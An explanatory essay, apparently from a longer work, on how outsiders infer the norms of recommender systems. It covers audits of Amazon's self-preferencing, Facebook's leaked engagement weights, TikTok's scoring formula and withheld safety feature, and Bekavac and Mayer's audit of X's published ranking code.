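To find out what put a product first, the reporters left out advertisements and paired the first product on a page with the second, which gave them 1,415 pairs. For each pair they recorded the differences in star rating and number of reviews, and whether each product was an Amazon brand, sold by Amazon, shipped by Amazon, or among the most clicked products for popular searches. They added a random number as a control.

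The reporters' surrogate was a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree checks up to three conditions for a pair of products, such as whether one has many more reviews, and then votes on which product came first. The reporters repeatedly trained the forest on part of the data and tested it on the rest. They also retrained it leaving out one feature at a time.

| Features available to the model | Correct predictions |
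|---|---|
| All seven | 73.2% |
| Without "sold by Amazon" | 72.4% |
| Without the random number | 72.3% |
| Without "most clicked" | 72.2% |
| Without star ratings | 71.9% |
| Without "shipped by Amazon" | 71.9% |
| Without number of reviews | 69.9% |
| Without "Amazon brand" | 63.5% |

Removing the random number lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, even though that number can't have affected Amazon's ranking. A drop of about one point is therefore no evidence that a feature matters. Removing star ratings lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but the 9.7-point drop from removing "Amazon brand" is much harder to dismiss.

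A model that knew only which products were Amazon brands was right 70.7 per cent of the time. In pairs with two Amazon brands or none, such a model can only guess. If a is the share of pairs in which an Amazon brand came ahead of a competing one, and b is the share in which it came behind, the model's accuracy is

0.5 + (a − b) ÷ 2 = 0.707

so a − b is about 0.41. Out of every 100 pairs, Amazon's brand won in about 41 more than it lost.

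The Markup's companion article, *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021), describes a search for cereal in which Amazon's Happy Belly Cinnamon Crunch, with four stars and 1,010 reviews, came ahead of Cap'n Crunch, with five stars and 14,069 reviews. Of the Amazon brands in first place, 28 per cent had both lower ratings and fewer reviews than competing products further down the page. That figure needs to be compared with the same figure for competing brands in first place, because a page can hold 60 products and those brands may often have a better-rated product below them too.

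### Amazon's reply and the labelled slot

Amazon had told Congress in 2019 that its search results don't take into account whether a product is one of its own brands. Its spokesperson, Nell Rona, told The Markup that "we do not favor our store brand products through search". She didn't dispute the data or the analysis, and declined to answer dozens of specific questions.

About 84 per cent of the Amazon brands in first place were labelled "featured from our brands". Rona's main argument was that these were "merchandising placements", and neither search results nor advertisements. The page's source code marked them as both, because they were in the grid of search results and had the same hidden tag as sponsored products. Mary Engle, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, told The Markup that Amazon's placement of its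 own products on its own site is advertising even if no money changes hands.

The label affects what we can learn from the surrogate model. If Amazon filled the first place through a separate mechanism, the random forest mostly detected a reserved slot, and we can infer little from it about how Amazon scored everything else. Without the labelled products, Amazon brands held about 3 per cent of all first places, against 20.8 per cent for competing brands. Amazon's share is then 13 per cent of the first places that remain, which is still more than its brands' 7 per cent share of unsponsored products, but a much smaller advantage than when the labelled products are included.

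Rona's reply therefore doesn't help Amazon much. A slot that only Amazon's brands can fill is about as clear a preference for the company's own goods as an outsider could find. But the evidence for that preference is the label, which anyone could have read without using a random forest.

### How a feature can predict rank without affecting it

The unlabelled products were a harder problem because the reporters had no data on sales or returns and only limited data on clicks. They also left out price because package sizes varied. A hidden feature correlated with Amazon's brands could therefore produce the same pattern.

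Suppose a shop ranks kettles only by last month's sales, which it keeps secret:

| Place | Shop's own brand? | Stars | Sales (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 4.2 | 900 |
| 2 | Yes | 4.3 | 800 |
| 3 | No | 4.6 | 700 |
| 4 | No | 4.5 | 500 |
| 5 | Yes | 4.1 | 400 |
| 6 | No | 4.7 | 300 |

Pairing each of the shop's kettles with each competitor's gives nine pairs. The rule "own brand first" orders seven of them correctly, and "more stars first" orders two correctly. A surrogate given only brand and stars will rely on brand and predict well, even though the shop's formula doesn't include brand. If the shop's kettles sell well because they are cheap, changing their brand name would not change the order.

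Adding sales to the model can hide real favouritism. JT Meng, a former manager of Amazon's house brands, told The Markup about "search seeding", in which staff gave a new Amazon product the search position of an established competitor for six months or longer. He said the practice had ended by the time he left in 2016. A product launched this way gains sales from its position, so a researcher who later compares products with equal sales will not detect the favouritism.

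A formula can also favour a company's goods without including a term for them. If it rewards fast delivery from Amazon's own warehouses, Amazon's brands will gain, and so will competitors who pay Amazon to store and ship their products. Amazon's statement to Congress could be literally true of such a formula.

### Comparisons that narrow the possibilities

Comparing the same product under two sellers removes most hidden differences in quality. Several companies often sell the same item on Amazon, and Amazon picks one as the default seller in the "buy box" on the product's page. In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) followed 2,276 products in Germany, France and Britain from May 2020 to January 2021. They asked whether a product became easier to find in unpaid search results on days when Amazon was its default seller.

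The raw data for best-selling products showed an advantage of 11 per cent in Germany, 22 per cent in France and 39 per cent in Britain. Once the researchers compared each product with itself and adjusted for price, sales rank, reviews and delivery, only the French best-sellers kept a statistically significant advantage, of 4.9 per cent. The other seven samples showed no significant advantage, but the estimates were imprecise enough to miss a modest one. The estimate for German batteries was 24 per cent and still not significant.

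That test covers Amazon as a retailer. Only Amazon sells its own brands, so Jürgensmeier and Skiera instead compared 749 Amazon Basics products with close substitutes from other companies' private labels. After adjustment, the Amazon products were 46 to 50 per cent less visible in unpaid results. Jürgensmeier and Skiera suggest that Amazon may have held its brands back to avoid looking biased, or may have made up for their lower visibility with paid placements, where Amazon Basics products were 2.9 times as visible as the substitutes.

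The size of that penalty is doubtful. Before adjustment, Amazon Basics products were only about 10 per cent less visible. The rest of the gap appears because they sold better and had 4.5 times as many reviews, so the model predicts higher places for them. If some of those sales came from paid placements, the model overstates the penalty in the unpaid ranking.

*Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) also reports that, in its data on batteries, Amazon's own products received an average of 520 recommendations in sponsored results, compared with 46 in unpaid ones.

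For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record 3,019 searches by 184 Americans in 2022. These were searches by real shoppers, which The Markup's browser couldn't reproduce. Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search. After the researchers adjusted for price, ratings, delivery, stock and how well the title matched the query, the advantage fell to 3.8 places, a little over half of what a sponsored listing gained. These visible features explained more than a third of the advantage. Hidden features, such as how often people click on a product and buy it, might explain some or all of the rest, as Farronato and colleagues acknowledge.

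### Watching the ranking change

In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) built a test on the premise that a hidden difference in quality is unlikely to vanish in a week. The Digital Markets Act is a European Union law that forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from others. The European Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023. Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on Amazon's sites in 22 countries, from the summer before the designation until March 2024.

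In lists of roughly 150 products, Amazon's brands at first ranked about 30 places better than their price, ratings and delivery would predict. Around the end of October 2023, this advantage dropped abruptly to about 20 places and stayed there. Other common brands, such as Logitech and Samsung, showed no such change. The remaining advantage could reflect favouritism or an appeal that the data don't capture. The ten-place drop is better evidence of favouritism, because shoppers' opinion of Amazon Basics probably didn't change that autumn.

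It is less clear what Amazon changed. The same Amazon product in the same search fell only about two places. Most of the drop came from a change in which Amazon products appeared, and their share of listings fell by about a third. Amazon might have closed a reserved slot, which would fit the fact that a cluster of its brands disappeared from the top 25 places. It might also have stopped selling some of its products, which would alter the listings without any change to the ranking. Waldfogel also cannot attribute the drop to the European law alone, because the advantage shrank outside the EU too and the FTC sued Amazon in the same September.

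The 2021 findings describe the first page of Amazon's American site on a single day, and the later audits suggest that Amazon's treatment of its own brands has changed since.

### Tests that need an experiment

The most direct comparison would put products in random positions. *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) proposes that a platform do this for a tiny share of its traffic, perhaps one visit in 10,000. The platform would learn how often shoppers buy each product at each position, whatever its usual rank. Under Haupt's definition, ownership may influence the ranking only through the purchases these data predict. Amazon may therefore rank its own batteries higher if shoppers prefer them, but it is favouring itself if they rank above others with the same predicted purchases.

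Outsiders can alter what volunteers see on Amazon, even though they can't randomise its ranking. In Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay's *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), a browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one group of shoppers and random products from another. Without Amazon's brands, people chose items with similar prices and ratings but fewer reviews, and they didn't spend longer searching. The researchers then used a demand model to simulate moving Amazon's brands down to the positions their visible features justified. They estimated that shoppers would be slightly worse off, because some of them like those brands and benefit from finding them quickly.

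So a ranking can favour its owner without hurting the people who use it, at least in the short run. The estimate leaves out competitors who give up or never start, such as the kitchenware seller who told The Markup that he had dropped a new product when he saw he would be up against Amazon's brands. (One of the three researchers, Andrey Fradkin, took a job at Amazon after they had finished the study.)

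### What regulators and courts have added

In its lawsuit of September 2023, the FTC alleges that Amazon biases its search results towards its own products even when it knows that competing ones are better, according to The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023). An outside audit can measure the bias, but only internal records or testimony could prove what Amazon knew. The claim remains an allegation, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether the trial can begin in late March 2027 as planned.

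In August 2026, the FTC (2026) and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it secretly inflated the price of advertisements in its shop. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the alleged overcharge at more than $20 billion. If true, the allegations show what sellers paid for prominence, but not how Amazon ranks products that nobody paid to promote.

Under a 2019 EU regulation, Amazon lists the main factors in its ranking, such as how often people buy an item, its price and its delivery speed, but it doesn't disclose how much each one counts. Jürgensmeier and Skiera used this list to choose the features for their model. In a March 2024 compliance report, which Waldfogel quotes, Amazon said that its ranking models "do not differentiate" between its own products and other companies'. Waldfogel points out that if this was true by then, the larger advantage Amazon's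 products had the previous summer looks like self-preferencing.

### How a commercial norm differs from a political one

Auditors face much the same difficulties whether they study commercial or political norms. They need a baseline, and they need to know whether a system rewards the property they are studying or something that accompanies it, which might be sales on Amazon or angry replies on X. The boost to Elon Musk's posts in 2023 was arguably self-preferencing too.

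A commercial norm is easier to define than one about politics or values. People disagree about whether a post is conservative or expresses tradition, but whether Amazon owns a brand is a matter of fact, even if compiling the list is tedious. Amazon also has a clear motive to favor its own brands, and European law already forbids that preference.

The largest difference is in what counts as a good excuse. Under Haupt's definition, a shop may rank its own kettle first if shoppers are more likely to buy it. By the same rule, a political feed could promote one party's posts if users were more likely to react to them. Many people would accept that defence for kettles, but far fewer would accept it for an election, where people often object precisely because the feed rewards whatever gets a reaction.

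## Facebook and TikTok: outside inferences checked against internal documents

Outsiders who infer a recommender's norms rarely learn whether they were right, but Facebook and TikTok are partial exceptions. Frances Haugen leaked a large collection of Facebook's internal documents in 2021, the New York Times obtained a TikTok document later that year, and lawsuits have since revealed more of TikTok's records. Several of the outsiders' inferences about the two systems can now be compared with what the companies' staff wrote.

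### Nine values from patents and press releases

DeVito (2017), in *From Editors to Algorithms*, asked what had taken the place of an editor's news judgement on Facebook. He couldn't examine the News Feed directly, because Facebook kept it secret and changed it constantly. Instead he analysed the company's patents, press releases and filings with the American stock market regulator, much as Rieder and colleagues later read YouTube's papers. He found nine values, which he ranked in this order:

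1. friend relationships
2. interests the user has stated explicitly
3. the user's earlier engagement
4. preferences implied by the user's behaviour
5. the age of the post
6. the platform's own priorities
7. the user's relationships with pages
8. negative preferences, such as hiding a post
9. the quality of the content

Friendship also seemed to influence the other eight values. DeVito had to decide how far to trust each document. In a correction to the article, he explains that he treated one presentation as authoritative because Sanghvi, whose name is on most of the relevant patents, was present.

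A ranking made from such material reflects what Facebook chose to stress, but not how many points each value was worth in a score. Facebook also made the top-ranked value public itself when it announced in June 2016 that its feed put friends and family first (Slate, 2016).

### Facebook's points system

Most of the leaked ranking documents concern the feed after January 2018, when Facebook adopted its metric of "meaningful social interactions". *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the weights that the Wall Street Journal published. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as the heart or the angry face, or a reshare without text was worth 5. A significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on the relationship between the people involved, such as whether they were friends or members of the same group.

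Facebook's staff knew that these numbers were a choice. According to a CNN report republished by the television station KEYT, they asked in an internal note how to use rigorous research to decide, "in a little over one month", how much a like should count relative to a comment. The team surveyed tens of thousands of users and analysed the company's data, but also relied on trial and error and its own judgement.

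Facebook gave each reaction five points because it believed an emoji showed a stronger emotional impression than a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that a staff member warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like (The Hill, *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*), but doing so helped those posts spread.

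Facebook considered lowering the weight of reactions in 2019 but dropped the plan at the last moment. In 2020 it cut their weight to 1.5 points, and that September it set the weight of the angry face to zero. Merrill and Oremus report that users then got less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before.

The angry face may have taken more than its share of the blame, as an invented example shows. A family photo gets 200 likes and 10 hearts, and a post about immigration gets 20 likes, 20 angry faces and 10 significant comments. Under the weights of 2018, the photo earns 200 + 50 = 250 points and the immigration post 20 + 100 + 300 = 420. With reactions at 1.5, the totals are 215 and 350. Even if the angry face counts for nothing, the comments alone are worth 300, as long as they keep their old weight. (The actual ranking used predictions of what each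 user would do, not totals like these.)

### How the outside readings of Facebook held up

DeVito was right that friendship influenced everything else, since the multipliers changed a comment's value depending on who wrote it to whom. He was also right about engagement and the platform's own priorities. Facebook introduced the new metric when engagement was falling, but did not emphasise this when it talked publicly about friends and family.

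DeVito's list leaves out what turned out to matter most, which is how much a comment counted relative to a like. That is a limit of his sources, because a patent can describe a weighted sum without giving the weights. Someone who knew all nine values and their order still couldn't have predicted that the immigration post would rank above the family photo. He also listed negative preferences as a value, and Facebook did have ways to hide a post, but it counted angry reactions in a post's favour. Other differences arose because DeVito wrote before the 2018 change, so the leaks can't show whether his order was right for the feed he studied.

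People who tracked how posts performed came closer to identifying the effect. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found that, after the change, articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and the angry reaction dominated many pages, with Fox News receiving the most angry reactions. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had drawn a similar conclusion from his company's traffic. He complained to Facebook in 2018 that a post mocking white people, which readers argued about in 16,000 comments, did very well while articles on self-care and animals struggled.

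Neither could have distinguished the effect of Facebook's weights from that of the public's mood in those years. The 2019 report counted reactions, which may show only that people were angrier about what they saw. The internal documents supplied the missing evidence that Facebook counted a reaction as five likes and that its own analysts had linked bad material to posts with angry reactions.

### What the Journal's bots could tell

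In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation that used more than 100 automated TikTok accounts. 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal* explains that each account had interests the reporters didn't disclose to TikTok, and expressed them by pausing on or rewatching videos with related hashtags or images. The newspaper concluded that how long people linger on each video is the only important information TikTok needs to work out what they want.

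One of the bots lingered on sad videos. After 224 videos, or about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 per cent of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression, according to 9to5Mac. TikTok replied that the bots did not behave like real users.

That December the New York Times columnist Ben Smith described an internal document written for TikTok employees. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, lists four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The document also contains a scoring formula:

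score = (P_like × V_like) + (P_comment × V_comment) + (E_playtime × V_playtime) + (P_play × V_play)

This is another weighted sum of predictions, with E for the expected viewing time and V for the weights. The first two terms are more plausibly predictions about the individual viewer than counts of the likes and comments a video already has, which is how Gizmodo Australia read them. The formula confirms that viewing time counts, but not that it counts most, because Smith's article gives no values for the weights.

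The bots couldn't have established that either. An example with invented numbers compares a sad video with a cat video, leaves out comments and plays, and sets V_playtime at 1 and V_like at 1,000. The bot has never liked anything, so the system predicts the same 0.02 chance of a like for both videos. It predicts that the bot will watch the sad video for 30 seconds and the cat video for 10.

| | Likes | Viewing time | Score |
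|---|---|---|---|
| Sad video, for the bot | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Cat video, for the bot | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cat video, for a viewer who likes cats | 0.06 × 1,000 = 60 | 10 | 70 |

The sad video ranks higher for the bot however large V_like is, because the like terms are equal and cancel out. For a person who lingers on sad videos but tends to like cat videos, the cat video ranks higher. An account that only lingers can therefore show that lingering is enough to steer a feed, but not how its effect compares with that of liking. To compare them, the newspaper would have needed accounts that liked one kind of video and lingered on another.

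The bots also could not detect "creator value", because they never posted anything. We Got This Covered reports that the formula's writers called it "highly simplified" and said the real equation was much more complicated but followed the same logic. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the New York Times, found that it gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions. In a comment that FlowingData (2021) reprints, he called the design "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" and credited TikTok's success to its huge amounts of data and its engaged users.

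### What the court records added

Fourteen state attorneys general investigated TikTok for more than two years and sued it in October 2024. Kentucky did not properly redact its complaint, so reporters could read the hidden passages. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes the internal company messages and research in those passages.

Some of the internal documents directly support what the Journal found with its bots. TikTok employees had run similar tests, and one wrote that after following several accounts devoted to sadness, it took 20 minutes to end up in a "negative" filter bubble, meaning a feed full of one kind of material. The employee used follows and the bots used viewing time, but both led to the same result. TikTok's objection that bots are unlike people seems weaker given that a person on its own staff got that result too.

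The records also provide evidence of the company's intentions, which bots can't reveal. TikTok introduced a tool to help teenagers limit their time in the app, and in tests it reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. MPR News (2024) quotes a project manager who said that the tool's real purpose was to improve public trust through media coverage, and that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent". One manager's remark isn't company policy, but Kentucky's lawyers add that TikTok did not revisit the issue after the test.

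Outsiders had missed one alleged norm. Kentucky's lawyers wrote that TikTok had changed its algorithm to show fewer people it considered unattractive, and so promoted a narrow standard of beauty, according to Michigan Public (2024). The leaked formula contains no sign of this. An auditor could have tested for it by rating the looks of the people in recommended videos, but would first have had to suspect it, and then to rule out that attractive people were recommended more only because viewers watch them for longer.

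TikTok said that the complaint picked out misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

### An experiment that withheld a safeguard

In August 2026 Olivia Carville of Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential 14-page TikTok document from March 2023. Her article, *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions*, explains that TikTok changed its recommender in 2021 to stop it from flooding people with harmful content on a single theme. By early 2022 the new version had reached 90 per cent of American users. TikTok kept the other 10 per cent, about 15 million people, on the old version as a control group.

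Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's staff reviewed 7,563 videos that his account had received in his last two weeks. They found that 73 per cent dealt with themes such as sadness, breakups or mental health struggles without breaking the rules, and that almost 10 per cent broke the rules. They wrote that a safeguard had not applied to his account "by design". They also thought his searches for songs about loneliness and hopelessness had probably set off the recommendations.

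So a real teenager's feed came to resemble that of the Journal's sad bot. The Journal had studied the recommender before the safeguard existed, and the control group was still using a version without it. The document supports the Journal's finding about what that version could do. It can't establish what part the videos played in the teenager's death, and it concerns only one account, chosen because a journalist had asked about it.

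The document is more revealing about TikTok's priorities, because in it staff described the decision as a "delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", or daily active users. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was routine and was meant to check whether safety changes worked. A control group could serve that purpose or measure the effect on daily use. But the quotation shows that the company wanted to know how much the safety changes reduced use of the app, and a feed contains no such evidence about norms.

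Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* raises the question of whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if it had hurt those figures. Nobody outside the company can say, because the published accounts don't include the result of the experiment. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for the result in a letter to TikTok (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether the company had ever abandoned a safety feature because of its effect on growth, and gave it until 1 September to answer. Businessweek published the document itself a few days after that date, according to Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026).

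The experiment also matters for audits of TikTok that use automated accounts. If new accounts entered the control group at the same rate as others, an auditor who compared two American accounts in 2022 had an 18 per cent chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) of comparing two different recommenders, and nothing on the screen would have shown it. Large samples help, and the election audit of 2024 used hundreds of runs, but studies with one account per condition have no protection against this error. Large platforms run many such tests at once, so "the TikTok algorithm" is a family of slightly different systems.

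The document also gives some support to Aarne's guess that TikTok changed the recommender after the Journal's investigation, though the document covers American users and he ran his accounts in a Finnish context.

### The election experiments that Facebook helped to run

A company can also open its system voluntarily. For the 2020 American election, Facebook let outside academics work with its own researchers to design experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users from the ranked feed to a chronological one from late September to late December, while a control group kept the ranked feed.

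People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook. They saw less uncivil content but more political content, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was more than two thirds higher. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change measurably. Compared with the chronological feed, Facebook's ranking appeared to promote uncivil content and hold back untrustworthy sources. The finding about untrustworthy sources seems at odds with the leaked documents, in which staff worried that the ranking was spreading misinformation.

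In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation based on a series of emergency changes that Facebook had made to the News Feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Because of these changes, the study's control group saw less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to such news fell by at least 24 per cent while the measures were in force. They argued that readers of the original article might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces misinformation.

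Guess and colleagues have stood by their results, which compare the two feeds as they were in those months. Meta, then called Facebook, publicly announced emergency measures in 2020, and the New York Times reported that November that Facebook had given more weight to its internal scores for publisher quality. Public knowledge of these changes doesn't answer the criticism, because a reader of the 2023 article would still have taken the control group's feed for the normal one.

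It is uncertain how much difference the measures made. Suppose they lowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy posts by 24 per cent throughout the study and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the chronological feed's share would have been about 27 per cent higher than the ranked feed's (1.67 × 0.76 = 1.27), instead of 67 per cent higher. On that rough calculation, the ranking still reduced the share of untrustworthy posts, but by far less. The measures' true effect could have been larger, since 24 per cent is a minimum, or smaller, since they covered only part of the period and probably reduced untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed too.

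Later work by the same project supports the premise of the criticism. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced about a billion reshared posts and found that the spread of misinformation fell sharply when Facebook moderated most aggressively.

Michael Wagner, a communication researcher and the project's independent rapporteur, called the arrangement "independence by permission". He thought the academics' work was rigorous, but they could ask only about parts of the system they knew existed. An experiment inside the company solves the problem of establishing cause and effect in outside audits, but it doesn't show which version of the recommender the researchers are measuring or how long their findings will hold.

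### What leaks leave out

The internal documents used to check outside inferences are a selected sample. Haugen copied what she thought the public should see, and news organisations then chose which parts to report. Gizmodo, which published some of the ranking papers, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". In the lawsuits over harm to young people, four companies handed over more than six million documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers quote the most damaging ones. A memo in which staff rejected a change because it would have hurt users is less likely to reach a newspaper. These documents are therefore good evidence that a concern or practice existed, but not of how common it was.

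Internal documents also go out of date. Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in 2021 that the company continually updated its formula, and the weights in the documents had already changed several times by then. Meta now says its system uses thousands of signals to predict what people will find interesting, but it doesn't publish the weights, so readers can't assume that a comment still counts as much as 30 likes.

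Even a genuine, recent document may describe a change that never happened. Anyone who had found only the 2019 proposal to lower Facebook's reaction weights could have reported the cut a year too early. The same problem applies to the 2023 TikTok document, which recommended limiting the control group to less than 1 per cent of users and each person's time in it to seven days. An update added that a tenfold cut would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the safeguard. TikTok says it has since refined how it runs such tests but hasn't said whether it adopted either limit.

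## X: what the published code shows and leaves out

X publishes much of its code voluntarily, whereas outsiders learned Facebook's weights and TikTok's formula from leaks. The company, then called Twitter, released the first version on 31 March 2023, and Elon Musk wrote that anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Twitter left out the code behind its advertisements. It also withheld its training data and the parameters its models had learned, citing users' safety and privacy.

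X updated this repository in July 2023 and September 2025. In January 2026 it opened a second repository with a rewritten system, and in August 2026 it added the weights of the ranking formula. Bekavac and Mayer audited the first repository as it stood after the 2025 update. They did not analyse the second repository, and its contents change some of their conclusions.

### Walking backwards from the timeline

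Much of what determines a feed lies outside the repository, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished product instead of trying to read all of the code. They used X's help pages and its executives' posts to list the components that X described as live or new. Then, starting from the code that assembles the timeline, they traced each component's inputs back towards their sources. Each trace ended either inside the repository or at something the repository doesn't contain, which they call a dead end.

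They also checked whether each component was reachable, meaning that the pipeline X registers for the For You feed actually calls it. Old code can sit in a repository for years after the last program stopped using it. Bekavac and Mayer set such code aside and sorted the rest into four classes:

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 |
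| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | The multiplier that marks down posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model |
| Opaque | A name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

The reputation formula is

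reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw score)

rounded and kept between 0 and 100. The raw score measures an account's position in the network of who follows whom. A raw score of one ten-millionth gives a reputation of 46, before a further penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but it says little about the feed. In the 2025 code, reputation reaches the timeline only as one input to a ranking model that X hasn't released, so a component can be fully inspectable while its effect remains unknown.

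### One reply on its way to a stranger

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with one post. A user who pays for X Premium, the subscription that comes with a blue check mark, replies to someone, and the system evaluates whether to show the reply to a viewer who doesn't follow that user.

The reply must first become a candidate. A service merges posts from about 35 sources outside the viewer's network, and settings stored elsewhere determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies. The reply must then pass a set of fully inspectable rules, which require it to be less than 48 hours old, not a duplicate, and not already seen by the viewer.

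Next, the system looks up information about the post. It gets the author's paid status from X's user database, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests from another service, and Grok's labels if X has switched them on. The published code contains the requests for this information but none of the services that answer them.

A ranking model called Navi uses this information to predict 15 kinds of engagement, and the system adds up the predictions with weights. The code then applies two multipliers, one because the viewer doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Both have a default of 0.75:

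0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

With these defaults, the reply needs a base score almost 1.8 times that of an original post from a followed account to rank equally with it.

If the reply scores well enough, it may still have to pass four filters that remove posts Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with about 20 other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at positions fixed in the code. The code for one module, a video carousel, is missing altogether.

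### Thirteen dead ends

The audit found 13 places where running code depends on something X left out:

| Component | What is missing | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | The model, its inputs and what it has learned | Interface only |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | The model and the definitions of the actions it predicts | Interface only |
| Match between viewer and post | The services that compute it | Interface only |
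| Reputation score | Settings and data for the calculation | Parameter-dependent |
| Grok's labels | The prompts and the model | Interface only |
| Meaning of Grok's labels | The definitions and the full set | Opaque |
| Grok's topic categories | The numbers that identify them | Interface only |
| Evergreen posts | How X selects them | Opaque |
| Evergreen videos | How X fills the index | Interface only |
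| Gold, grey and older check marks | How X assigns them | Opaque |
| Video carousel | The entire product | Opaque |
| 30 ranking weights | The values in use | Parameter-dependent |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen content and logging | The values in use | Parameter-dependent |

All 30 ranking weights default to zero. If X ran the code with those defaults, every post would get a base score of zero, so the real values must come from somewhere else. An outsider therefore can't assume that X uses any of the other defaults, including the two factors of 0.75. The code shows that the system predicts replies, likes and screenshots, but not which of these raise a post's score.

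Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide filtering and ranking fall into the two least inspectable classes. By their own classification, this is true of the models and the labels, but not of the ranking weights and multipliers, which are parameter-dependent, or the 48-hour limit, which is fully inspectable. This matters because a company can fix a parameter-dependent gap by publishing a list of numbers, as X later did.

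Companies usually justify secrecy as a way to prevent spam and protect trade secrets, and these reasons may excuse some of the omissions. Outsiders can't judge whether they excuse a particular one, but they can use the inventory to request specific missing items. In Europe, such requests have some legal backing.

### Labels from a language model

The 2025 update added a layer in which Grok reads posts and attaches up to 13 annotations to each. Some mark a post as spam, violent or low quality. Others give its topic, its political inclination and a score for "slop". The release doesn't define these terms. An auditor can see how the ranking code treats a post labeled as spam, but not how Grok chose the label.

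A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, a personal AI agent made by Meta. When Muse tries to open certain websites, it receives a message that they are on a "safety blocklist", but the list includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

The political label is the most sensitive. A comment in the code says it "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that uses it. However, the code can log each viewer's ID with the number of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts they received, though this logging is off by default. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’*, reports that Twitter's 2023 code had similar labels for the two American parties, also described as being for metrics only.

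A metric can influence a recommender without appearing in its formula. If engineers test two versions of the ranking and reject one because it shifts the political balance, the label has affected what people see, even though it appears nowhere in the ranking code. There is no evidence that X has done this, but the comment in the code wouldn't rule it out even if it were entirely accurate.

Language models also make audits harder to repeat. In 2023, X's safety decisions came from classifiers trained on labelled examples, and the published training code showed how at least one of them was built. Grok's labels depend on prompts, and running the model on the same post again may produce a different label. X generates the labels once and stores them, so auditors would need the stored labels, as well as the model and the prompts, to check past decisions.

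### Dead code and paid reach

X rebuilt the For You feed in 2025 but left three older pipelines in the repository. The files for these pipelines refer to 36 parameters that the code no longer defines. Bekavac and Mayer found all 36, with names and default values, in the July 2023 version. Nothing in the 2025 feed calls the code that uses them.

The leftover code includes filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and against links to competitors' sites. An auditor who searched the repository for suspicious words could have announced, based on code that no longer ran, that X was suppressing its rivals in 2025. The reachability check prevents this mistake only to the extent that the release is accurate, because it follows the pipelines that X registers in the published code, and X may run different ones.

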